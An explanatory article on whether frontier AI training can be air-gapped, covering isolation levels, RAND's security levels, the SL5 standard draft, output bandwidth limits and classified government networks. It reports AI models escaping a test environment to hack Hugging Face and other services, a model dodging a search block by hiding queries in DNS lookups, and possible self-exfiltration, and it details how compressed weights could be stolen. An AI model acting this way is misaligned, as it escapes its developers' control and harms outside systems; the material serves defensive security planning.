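# Air-gapping frontier AI training and its practical feasibility

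## What an air gap is and what it would protect in AI training

An air gap is the lack of any physical connection between two computer systems, so that data moves between them only when a person carries it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies air-gap their classified networks, and some industrial plants air-gap the computers that run their machinery. In 2026, after AI models under test at OpenAI broke into other companies' systems, many people asked why AI developers did not disconnect the models they train. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had cut those models off from the live internet, but its data centers stayed connected. No laboratory has announced that it air-gaps its whole development network.

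### The two halves of the definition

Under the usual definition, systems are air-gapped if they "are not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated", which means that people move the data by hand and control what moves. The definition comes from a glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also appears in a glossary for internet engineers. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes it in a discussion among the companies that set security rules for website certificates.

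The physical half rules out a cable, but it is less clear from the wording whether it also rules out radio. One participant in the same discussion proposed adding "or wirelessly" to settle this. Josefowitz expected something stricter of any system described as air-gapped: nobody should be able to overcome the separation without physically handling the equipment. A computer with its Wi-Fi switched off in the settings would fail that test, because software could switch it on again.

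A logical connection is any arrangement by which data from one system ends up in the other, whatever carries it. The glossary entry *air gap* gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who walks a disk from one to the other. The definition permits this as long as a person performs each transfer. A machine that swapped disks on a nightly schedule would break the air gap, even without a cable. Connecting the systems through a firewall would also break it, however strict the rules, because the cable is still there and a program controls what passes.

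Human control can require more than having a person carry the data. NIST's entry for *logical perimeter* places the air gap where an appropriate authority carries out "a reliable human review" of what leaves the system. A courier who copies a disk without looking at its contents meets the first definition but not this one. Neither definition is binding, as NIST cautions readers of its *Glossary* not to treat the entries as "official". TechTarget's *air gapping* explains that practitioners call the protected side of a gap the high side and the ordinary network the low side.

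### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts. Developers train a model in stages, and some stages need a network much more than others.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer assembles a very large collection of text and other material, and the model learns by repeatedly predicting what comes next in it. RAND, an American research organization, noted in a 2024 study of how to protect model weights from theft that developers often scrape this material from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, RAND cited a rumored figure of more than 10 terabytes of data and an estimate of thousands of GPU-years of computing (a GPU is the kind of chip that does the arithmetic).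 The developer needs the internet to collect the data but not for the pretraining run itself, because by then the data is stored near the chips.

A training run needs a very fast network inside the data center, because thousands of chips share the work and must constantly exchange partial results. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a protocol for moving data between GPUs that the company developed with Microsoft, NVIDIA and other hardware firms. When engineers say that training depends on the network, they often mean this internal one, which an air gap around the building would not affect.

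Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a fact on the web, and the training process rewards success. It needs tools for this, such as a browser, a place to run code and a way to install software, so this stage brings the internet into training itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports posts by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained in September that training draws on many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which the models practise. Nearly every post drew five to ten replies telling the company to disconnect its models, which the engineer thought showed how little the public knew about how laboratories work. The engineer was defending an employer, but the description of the work fits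 what OpenAI had to switch off that summer. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company paused inference (running a model to get output from it) on its research clusters wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

Developers evaluate a model both during and after training. They measure what it can do, including things they would not want a customer to do with it, and they remove the usual safeguards for some tests. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports OpenAI's statement that neither training nor "most evaluation" needs the live internet, which implies that some tests do.

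People and automated systems need the network at every stage. Researchers start and monitor training runs and change the code from their desks, while other systems check identities and collect logs. Once the model is finished, customers reach it online, and RAND observed that the need for constant availability limits how far a company can isolate a commercial model.

### Four degrees of isolation

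Isolation comes in degrees. Suppose, for example, a model in the middle of a training task needs a software library that its computer lacks.

With filtered egress, the computer stays on the internet, but software blocks data from leaving the network except to approved destinations. A model that needs a software library can download it in seconds from an approved source. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found this arrangement when he tested the closed environment where ChatGPT runs code for users. Ordinary web requests from the code failed, but the standard installation tools could fetch curated libraries through internal servers. That environment serves a product rather than a training run, though the mechanism is the same. Such controls are routine, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists them among the company's basic protections,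 alongside access controls and monitoring.

A model in an offline environment can't query live sources, so any material it needs must already be stored locally. OpenAI's version, as Engadget describes it, contains browsers, computer-use tools, places to run code and an "offline world" of web pages that the company indexed and stored in advance. In the surrounding data center, OpenAI reduced the connections through which models might get out but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

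In an isolated cluster with connected staff, the data center has no route to the internet, but the researchers keep ordinary laptops. A researcher in San Francisco downloads the library and sends it to the cluster through a gateway that checks the sender and the file. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists a similar measure, "network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet". However, Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that running and monitoring the experiments still requires certain outside connections, so OpenAI's arrangement seems to fall between an offline environment and an isolated cluster.

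A full air gap also isolates the researchers' workstations, leaving them without email or web search. To get a software library to a researcher, someone has to download it on an outside machine, copy it to a disk, have a colleague check it, and carry it in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that separating AI data centers from the internet would in effect mean putting the research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever else the centers are.

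News reports often confuse "training without the internet" with "air-gapped training". The first phrase describes what the model can reach, while the second covers every computer in the development network, including the one on a researcher's desk. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* states that OpenAI now trains its most powerful models with no network access, but also that its researchers still steer the experiments remotely, which requires a network. The headline of ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), which has OpenAI training its models "Without The Internet", is true of the models, but a reader could easily take it to mean the data centers. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) is more careful and states that the infrastructure is not physically disconnected.

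### Three dangers, and how much isolation each one calls for

People who want to isolate AI training are worried about three dangers: someone stealing the weights or the methods behind them, someone outside sabotaging the model, and the model harming outside systems. Each danger takes a different path through a network, so blocking each one would mean cutting different connections.

RAND studied the danger that a model's weights could be stolen. Few organizations have the data, computing power and know-how to make a frontier model, but the weights store the result in a set of files. A thief with those files needs only the model's architecture (its basic structure, which the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked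 permanently.

An offline environment limits what the model can reach, but it does little to stop a thief, who can use a researcher's account or laptop to get in the same way the researcher does. Isolating the cluster narrows that access, but if an internet-connected laptop can still send commands to the cluster, so can anyone who takes control of that laptop. Only a full air gap removes the remote route, and even with one, an employee could still carry out a disk.

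Even without a full air gap, the size of frontier weights helps protect them. They run to terabytes, which RAND expected to make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. If the only link out of a cluster carries one megabit per second, one terabyte takes about 93 days to leave. A cap on outgoing traffic is therefore a serious obstacle to anyone copying weights, even if staff stay connected. But a cap doesn't protect the methods, and even an air gap can't stop an engineer from leaving with them in memory. RAND pointed out that an architecture can leave this way, that it is far less information than the weights, and that many more employees need to know it.

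When a model acts on outside systems, the path starts at the model itself. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four unnamed services. They got out through a software vulnerability, according to Business Standard. The natural remedy is an offline environment. The researchers' laptops matter only if the model can reach them. A traffic cap is almost useless here, because a harmful command may be only a few bytes long. Clubic reports that in September another OpenAI model, whose direct requests to search engines were blocked, sent questions to a public chatbot by hiding them in the domain names it looked up.

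How much isolation is needed beyond an offline environment depends on how good the model is at breaking out. Business Standard reports that when OpenAI set AI agents to attack the services it had left connected, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched these vulnerabilities, but a more capable model might exploit any remaining connection. This is the best argument for isolating the whole cluster, but a weaker one for a full air gap, unless one thinks the model could escape through the researchers' machines or persuade the researchers to help it.

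An attacker could sabotage training by getting harmful material into the system, for example by planting misleading text on web pages that a developer will later collect, or by hiding a flaw in a software library that the training code uses. Controls on outgoing traffic don't prevent this, and an offline copy of the web contains whatever the original pages contained. A full air gap stops an intruder from altering files remotely, but it cannot keep out corruption that arrives on an approved disk. It does force everything through a few points where people can examine it, so the review matters about as much as the gap in protecting against sabotage. RAND acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity was important but confined its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights.

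### RAND's scale of security levels

How much protection is enough also depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, listed 38 routes to the weights, and asked experts how feasible each route was for each category. From this it built five security levels, each with its own benchmark of protective measures. The levels range from protection against amateurs to Security Level 5 (SL5), which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The feasibility scores are rounded averages of informed judgments, not measurements, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a standard for the top level, states on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach that level. Because the scale measures protection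 against theft, a company could in principle score well on it and still fail to contain its own model.

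## Designs for a fully isolated frontier training network

RAND asked for complete isolation at SL5. When a model is not serving customers, its weights would sit on a network with no outside connection, and strict transfer rules would stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

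The other SL5 measures are meant to stop the same attacker. The developer would supervise everyone who enters, disable most communication in the hardware, and accept software only from its own staff or an extremely reliable supplier. RAND called for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a failure in a critical service. This rule would defeat an attack RAND described, in which the attacker deliberately breaks an important service, expecting hurried staff to plug something in.

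RAND lists getting into air-gapped networks as one of its 38 attack routes, so it did not treat isolation as sufficient. One expert reported about 300 unintended communications a year on classified networks that test themselves for leaks. The experts disagreed more about the top security levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

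The exception for models in production is large because customers use the same weights that the isolated network protects. To close it, RAND recommended developing a device that runs AI models and works like a hardware security module, which is sealed and uses a secret without ever releasing it. This was still a proposal two years later, when *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argued for hardware of this kind and called securing weights against top-tier adversaries "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

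In June 2024, shortly after RAND's report, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more urgent case in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI that could do the work of an AI researcher within a few years, and thought laboratories were leaving its secrets open to Chinese espionage. He called for fully air-gapped data centers with physical security like that of the most secure military bases, and wanted researchers to work in SCIFs, the rooms the US government accredits for highly classified work. Unlike RAND, he wanted the same security for running models as for training them. He also thought companies could not do this without the government. He listed these measures but didn't explain how code, data and results would move through such a facility.

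### From a list of measures to a design

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides much of that missing design. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its many contributors include security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic, though a contribution does not imply endorsement. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary security controls to later versions.

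Thiergart and colleagues design for an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The network's typical user would be a laboratory close to automating AI research entirely. They expect such a laboratory to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Their design therefore avoids the production problem by supporting development, training and internal use, with no part that the public can reach.

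They also protect more than RAND did. Besides the weights, they cover research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use to imitate the model. They recognize that a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network. They expect defenses against state attackers to help with this, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned models.

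### The network and its enclaves

The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centers, as well as offices in cities such as San Francisco. This partly answers Adler's point that isolation would move researchers to Iowa. They could stay in the city, but their building would have to follow the same construction rules as the data center. Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules from the government's rules for SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and shielding keeps radio signals from escaping (a risk the TEMPEST rules address). All equipment is connected by cable, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

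The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the most sensitive weights. These include systems for training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). Less capable models stay outside the enclaves. Research experiments that AI models write and run themselves also stay outside, in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

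An enclave runs only code on an approved list. The code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, which the AI chips check before they run it. If someone alters the code after signing, the check fails. Researchers can't write code interactively inside an enclave, but Thiergart and colleagues let them work freely in the outer network, away from the weights. One of RAND's options for SL3 took nearly the opposite approach. It let engineers run any code they liked on the weights, but only on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device could enter or leave.

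Signatures don't stop an attacker from combining approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one approved operation might read a block of numbers and another might write a block to the output. Both have legitimate uses, but a program that alternates them could copy out the weights piece by piece. The draft suggests having the chip's built-in software check the sequence of operations, or allowing only larger bundles of operations already checked for leaks. It is unclear whether either method would work for ordinary training.

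The chips must also protect the weights from their host computers. Each chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, and encrypts it again before the host can read it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the host's processor for part of this isolation, and vendors don't claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. Engineers have to design these features into the silicon, so a laboratory that wants them must approach the manufacturer years ahead. The racks that hold the chips also need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of ten billion.

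### The limit on outgoing data

The most important control on theft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It works even if an attacker has defeated every other defense without anyone noticing. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit helps only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need, and Thiergart and colleagues state that a developer needs other controls if they aren't.

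These designs don't specify a limit on outbound bandwidth, and choosing one is hard because a thief can compress the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, which found that compression to about one bit per weight is probably achievable if the thief can retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. For a one-terabyte model that stores each weight in 16 bits, this would cut the time needed to send the weights out at one megabit per second from 93 days to less than six.

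A much lower limit would still work against a compressed model. In its discussion of SL3, RAND gave the example of a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, even the compressed model would take almost 18 years to extract. However, this is only about 110 bytes a second, and a single copy of a model that writes 100 tokens (about 75 words) a second produces roughly four times as much text. A laboratory with thousands of copies doing research would have to keep nearly all of their output inside the enclave.

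RAND suggested output limits that look reasonable but differ widely. One would hold total output to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. Another would allow each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all, for a total of 600 gigabytes a year. An attacker who controlled all of those accounts could take the compressed model in about five weeks. RAND advised developers to allow a large margin for compression, and its experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate work without stopping theft.

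The dispute may depend on how much useful information a model's output contains. Thiergart and colleagues propose removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or sending only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter design in which the most capable model would never send out full text. A weaker model outside would ask it questions, receive answers of a few bits, and write the text itself. Ordinary language also compresses more easily than weights, so compression can help the defender more than the thief.

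### Training across several sites

Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If more data has to leave an enclave than the limit allows, staff must encrypt it, put it on physical media and carry it. This is manageable for moving a finished model, but could make training one model across several sites impossible.

When two sites train the same model, each processes different data and computes gradients, which are the corrections to apply to the weights. The sites then have to combine their gradients, usually many times during the run. Each weight has one correction, so an uncompressed set of gradients is about as large as the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which considers slow links as a way to enforce treaties, suggests that a ten-hour wait to exchange gradients might be enough to deter developers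 from distributed training. It adds that weights someone could steal in ten hours would clearly not be secure. A limit on link speed that protects the weights must therefore be far stricter than one that makes this kind of training impractical.

The draft's one speculative workaround is for sites doing distributed reinforcement learning to synchronize their gradients once a day, with people carrying the disks between them. Otherwise, a laboratory would need to fit each training run into a single facility. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) explains that companies are instead moving toward spreading runs over several data centers, to get around the limits on space, power and cooling at any one of them.

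### One experiment, from a desk to the accelerators and back

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new reinforcement learning reward would make the laboratory's best model better at fixing code. She leaves her phone outside, passes through a pair of interlocking doors and sits down at a wired terminal. A second authorized person must also be in the secure area.

A developer writes her code on the SL5 Network and can try it on a weaker model without a full human review. If she needs a software library from the internet, somebody must bring it through a staging area, where the laboratory screens incoming material. Once the code works on the weaker model, she submits it for testing and signing.

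The signed code travels from San Francisco to the data center. At the edge of each site, it passes through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It then enters the data center's enclave through a controlled interface. The accelerators (the specialized chips that do the training) check the signature and confirm one another's identity before they exchange data, and then the training run starts.

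If the run crashes, she can't open a session inside the enclave. She has to work out the fault from whatever the program reported, correct the code outside, and have the new version tested and signed. If the run succeeds, the new weights stay in the enclave and she gets back only a summary, perhaps the share of programs the model repaired and a few sample answers. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, a one-megabyte file would take two and a half hours to get out if nobody else was using the allowance.

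Before a new model can run in a second data center, two people must authorize the copy, and at least one of them must belong to the small group with the highest internal clearance. The weights then travel by road or air on encrypted media.

### Whether this is an air gap

Thiergart and colleagues describe both the SL5 Network and the enclaves within it as air-gapped. The design only partly meets the strict definition of an air gap, which requires no physical connection and no automated data transfer.

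The enclaves are clearly not air-gapped, because a researcher's code enters and results return over a network. The hardware limit slows outgoing data but, like a firewall, leaves the connection in place. An enclave is better described as a tightly restricted part of a larger isolated network.

The SL5 Network has a better claim to being air-gapped, because the draft prohibits every connection to an outside network. Two sites joined by an encrypted link can count as one system with the air gap around both, but the link has to cross land that the laboratory doesn't control. A private fiber could pass Josefowitz's test of physical handling, since an attacker would have to dig it up or break into a building it passes through. But if a telecommunications company carries the traffic over shared equipment, an attacker who has broken into that company can send data to the outer of the two encryption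 devices from anywhere in the world. If both devices have a usable flaw, the attacker could get in without physically handling any equipment.

The draft allows "encrypted channels" between sites without requiring private fiber for all of them, but enclave traffic that leaves the secure area must run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even when encrypted. Such conduits are practical between neighboring buildings but seem impractical between California and Iowa. Guo and Tomlinson list links between data centers as a separate threat because these links expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or insert themselves between the two ends.

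The draft also may not meet the second condition, human control of transfers. Its overview includes both automated detection and human review of all data from outside, but its detailed rules require people to review only the material that the software flags, or even just a sample of it. The rules also don't specify how data moves from the staging area to the internal systems. A laboratory could comply by having a person approve and carry each transfer, but it could also comply by having a machine pass along everything that looked clean, which would not be an air gap under the strict definition.

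A single site with hand-carried transfers could be a true air gap, but a network over several sites is one only if its links are truly private. A shared link gives a remote attacker a path in, so the protection depends on the encryption devices having no flaw that the attacker knows about. Someone who hears "air-gapped" may assume that no such path exists.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance links against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They would accept commercially certified devices, but note that government contractors can get a stronger type certified by the National Security Agency, which might be preferable if the government cooperates.

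Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough. Their draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. Those at the top fill in a disclosure form modeled on the government's, and the company interviews them and their references and screens them again every 13 months. But a company can only use sources legally open to private employers, and laws in some American states may restrict how closely it can monitor people. They think that laboratories may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws.

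The vetting rules also raise a practical problem. Every terminal on the SL5 Network must be in a secure area, and only people at the highest vetting level may enter one without an escort. The draft describes that level as a role for custodians of the weights, so read literally, it would require a laboratory to vet almost every researcher as a custodian or have a custodian escort them all day. RAND's experts had already disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens.

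Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

The draft's target is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The plan keeps that option open without committing any company to use it. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its successor. If those forecasts are right, the models the design is meant to protect could arrive before the buildings and chips are ready.

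### What the US government has asked for

The US government has asked for more secure AI data centers, but it has not asked companies to air-gap frontier training. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers that can resist attacks by the most determined and capable states. The request appears in a passage on military and intelligence use, because AI will probably handle some of the government's most sensitive data. It mainly concerns data centers where the government uses models, rather than those where companies train them.

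A year later, NIST published a draft of Special Publication 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, as groundwork for future guidelines, and took comments on it until late September 2026. The draft mentions air-gapping once, in a discussion of privacy and data protection laws. According to the draft, data centers that handle regulated data need several kinds of protection and "sometimes physical air-gapping to ensure that training sets remain untainted and legally compliant". The sentence does not recommend air-gapping to prevent theft of the weights or to stop a model from reaching the internet.

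The data center that Guo and Tomlinson describe connects to outside networks through an access zone, which receives requests from users and exchanges data with external storage. They expect some high-security centers to limit the rate of data transfer through this zone in either direction, much as the SL5 enclave limits outgoing data, but they set no figure. They also warn that AI agents can now act as insiders. Their draft leaves the building, supply chain and staff to a separate effort, although the SL5 standard treats all three as essential. They acknowledge that there are still no established standards specifically for AI data center security.

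## Classified networks and air-gapped government clouds as models

The US government has run large isolated networks for decades, and the SL5 draft borrows heavily from them. SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) carries information classified up to Secret, and JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) carries Top Secret intelligence. Both are separate from the public internet, yet they reach military bases on several continents. Since 2014, cloud companies have also run isolated copies of their services for intelligence agencies, and some of these now host AI models.

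### Networks that span continents

SIPRNet gives its users email, web pages and file transfer, much as an office network would. According to *Secret IP*, a description by the Defense Information Systems Agency, sites connect at speeds from 56 kilobits to one gigabit per second and supply their own encryption devices. Central gateways link SIPRNet to Secret-level information held by other federal agencies, the intelligence community and allies, so its users can exchange data with many outside organizations without using the internet.

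JWICS dates from the Gulf War, when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) needed to send secure voice and video to the Pentagon. In 2011, it carried the live feed from Pakistan on which President Obama watched the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA details push to modernize top-secret network* (2021). DIA's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, told a conference in 2023 that more than a million people depended on the network (Breaking Defense, 2023).

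Running separate long-distance cables for each network is very expensive. Route Fifty's *New backbone pumps up DISN* (1997) describes how the Pentagon stopped doing so and put SIPRNet on the same circuits as NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. Engineers kept the two apart by encrypting SIPRNet's traffic, giving each network its own routing tables (the lists that determine where data goes next) and assigning each a separate channel on the line. The government still sends classified traffic over lines it doesn't fully trust. A device at the edge of each site encrypts the data before it leaves, so someone who controls the line can block the data but can't read it.

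SIPRNet does not meet the strict definition of an air gap because, as on the SL5 Network's shared links, a remote attacker could reach the encryption devices. Its security depends on those devices and on the guarded rooms at each end. But the precedent is useful to a laboratory with researchers in San Francisco and a data center in Iowa, because the military has relied on this kind of arrangement since at least the 1990s. However, the military has encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), which a private company might not be able to get.

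Classified networks such as JWICS are hard to keep up to date. Edwards (2022) quotes the head of the JWICS program office as saying that the DIA had "historically not been able to keep up with a good tech refresh cycle". The DIA has since been replacing old routers, switches and encryption devices, and adding spare equipment at the main nodes. Federal News Network reports that it also began inspecting local networks after they join JWICS, instead of relying on a single assessment when they first connect. Its inspectors carried out several dozen inspections in a year, checking user accounts, software patches and how well each site monitors for insider threats. Insider monitoring became more urgent after an Air National Guardsman with access to JWICS allegedly posted hundreds of classified documents online.

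### Rooms, wiring and accreditation

People use JWICS from inside SCIFs. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical standards, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, set the construction rules for these rooms. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, the part of the SL5 draft that adapts these rules, describes the main ones. The walls must block enough sound that nobody outside can follow a conversation. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and unable to open. Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes where classified material is left out in the room, or within 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers.

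Every duct, pipe and power cable that passes through the wall must preserve the barrier. An office might have a few ventilation ducts to protect, but a hall full of AI chips would have many more openings because it needs far more power and cooling. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* says that SL5 may need an updated version of the directive, with additions for AI data centers.

The TEMPEST rules cover signals that equipment gives off by accident. A computer's radio emissions can reveal the data it is processing, and traces of that data can also travel along its power line, so SL5 facilities would need dedicated power-conditioning equipment as well as radio shielding. Government engineers also keep "red" wiring, which carries unencrypted secrets, apart from "black" wiring, which carries encrypted or ordinary data. A black cable running beside a red one could pick up its signal and carry it out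 of the building. The SL5 draft applies the same colors to whole areas. A Red Zone contains every system with network access to protected information, and a Black Zone in the same building has no network path to that information.

Before a classified system can operate, an official must accredit it by formally accepting its remaining risks. The rooms and the computers need separate approvals. Amazon Web Services' Top Secret cloud, for example, is accredited under an intelligence directive, ICD 503, and a NIST catalog of security controls. Approval can also depend on where the equipment is. A site that moved its SIPRNet equipment from its documented location could lose its accreditation. Operators of AI data centers often replace and rearrange hardware, so an accrediting official would have to approve many kinds of change in advance.

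The people drafting SL5 are working on this mismatch. NIST's (2026) program for a July workshop on data center security includes a talk on "AI705", a proposed adaptation of ICD 705 for frontier AI data centers. In another talk, "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", an AWS speaker compared security in AI and scientific supercomputing.

### Commercial clouds behind a gap

The intelligence agencies wanted the convenience of a commercial cloud without an internet connection. In 2013 they signed a contract with AWS for a reported $600 million, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017). AWS essentially reproduced its public cloud on secure premises for the 17 members of the intelligence community. This Top Secret region opened in 2014, and AWS describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. A Secret region followed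 in 2017.

AWS later opened a second Top Secret region more than 1,000 miles from the first, and customers can automatically copy data between them. The air gap holds if both regions are inside the same boundary, but the link between them needs as much protection as any other long-distance connection. US citizens with security clearances support the Top Secret cloud around the clock. Microsoft and Google also offer isolated clouds. Google Distributed Cloud can run in a customer's own building.

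New software has to cross into these systems from outside. The DIA moved its software development to an unclassified network, where programmers can use ordinary tools, and only the finished software has to cross to the agency's Secret and Top Secret networks. AWS's description of its Top Secret cloud doesn't explain how the company's own updates get in.

Customers in classified cloud regions have fewer products to choose from. AWS's software marketplace for its Secret region opened with 170 products from 30 vendors. In a more recent post, AWS advertises help for companies that want to bring commercial products into classified regions "in months rather than years". Even if this sales claim is accurate, months is a long wait for a researcher who needs a software library.

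### AI models on classified systems

In May 2024, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the service, although the intelligence community still had to test and accredit it. By then, GPT-4 had been available to the public for about 14 months.

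The model could read files but not learn from them, because William Chappell, the Microsoft executive responsible, wanted to make sure that a secret in one person's question could never appear in an answer to someone else. Analysts can still get answers based on classified documents if a separate program finds the relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. Fortune (2026) describes such systems, in which sensitive information stays in a secure library and the commercial model only processes what it receives.

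An AWS executive quoted by AIwire (2017) promised the intelligence agencies "a constant flow of the latest technology". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, describes a later shortage of chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the classified clouds had too few of them for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use those versions properly. The White House approved a $9 billion request, which still needed approval from Congress, and redirected $800 million for faster purchases. Even with this money, the agencies could not end the shortage quickly, because the chips need liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity, and companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data center for classified work.

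The air gap was only partly responsible for these delays. The agencies had also budgeted too little in earlier years for suitable buildings, and security approval takes time even on connected networks. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon tested ChatGPT for months before approving it for unclassified work. Government users can even get a model before the public does. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, which can run on an older generation of chips, before its general release. A frontier developer would already be buying the newest chips, so it might avoid the worst of these delays if it built its data center for isolation from the start.

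To get new models much sooner, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set a target in January 2026 of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also planned to give its three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at all classification levels. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the companies' AI could now run on networks for Secret data and on the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive or what it would pay.

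Replacing a model already in use on classified networks took months. Anthropic's Claude ran on these networks as part of Maven, a military intelligence system made by Palantir. After the government and Anthropic disagreed over the terms of use, President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using the company's products. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) reports that users were slow to give them up. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was nearly complete. Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic* relays BBC reporting that Claude was still in use for intelligence analysis a week before the Pentagon announced it had stopped. A researcher quoted there attributed the delay to the way Claude had been built into larger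 systems, which would be a problem on any network.

The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories also run AI and very large computers on classified networks. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was due to move to a classified network. Scientists from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would also have access. Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, which simulates nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 accelerators and uses about 30 megawatts.

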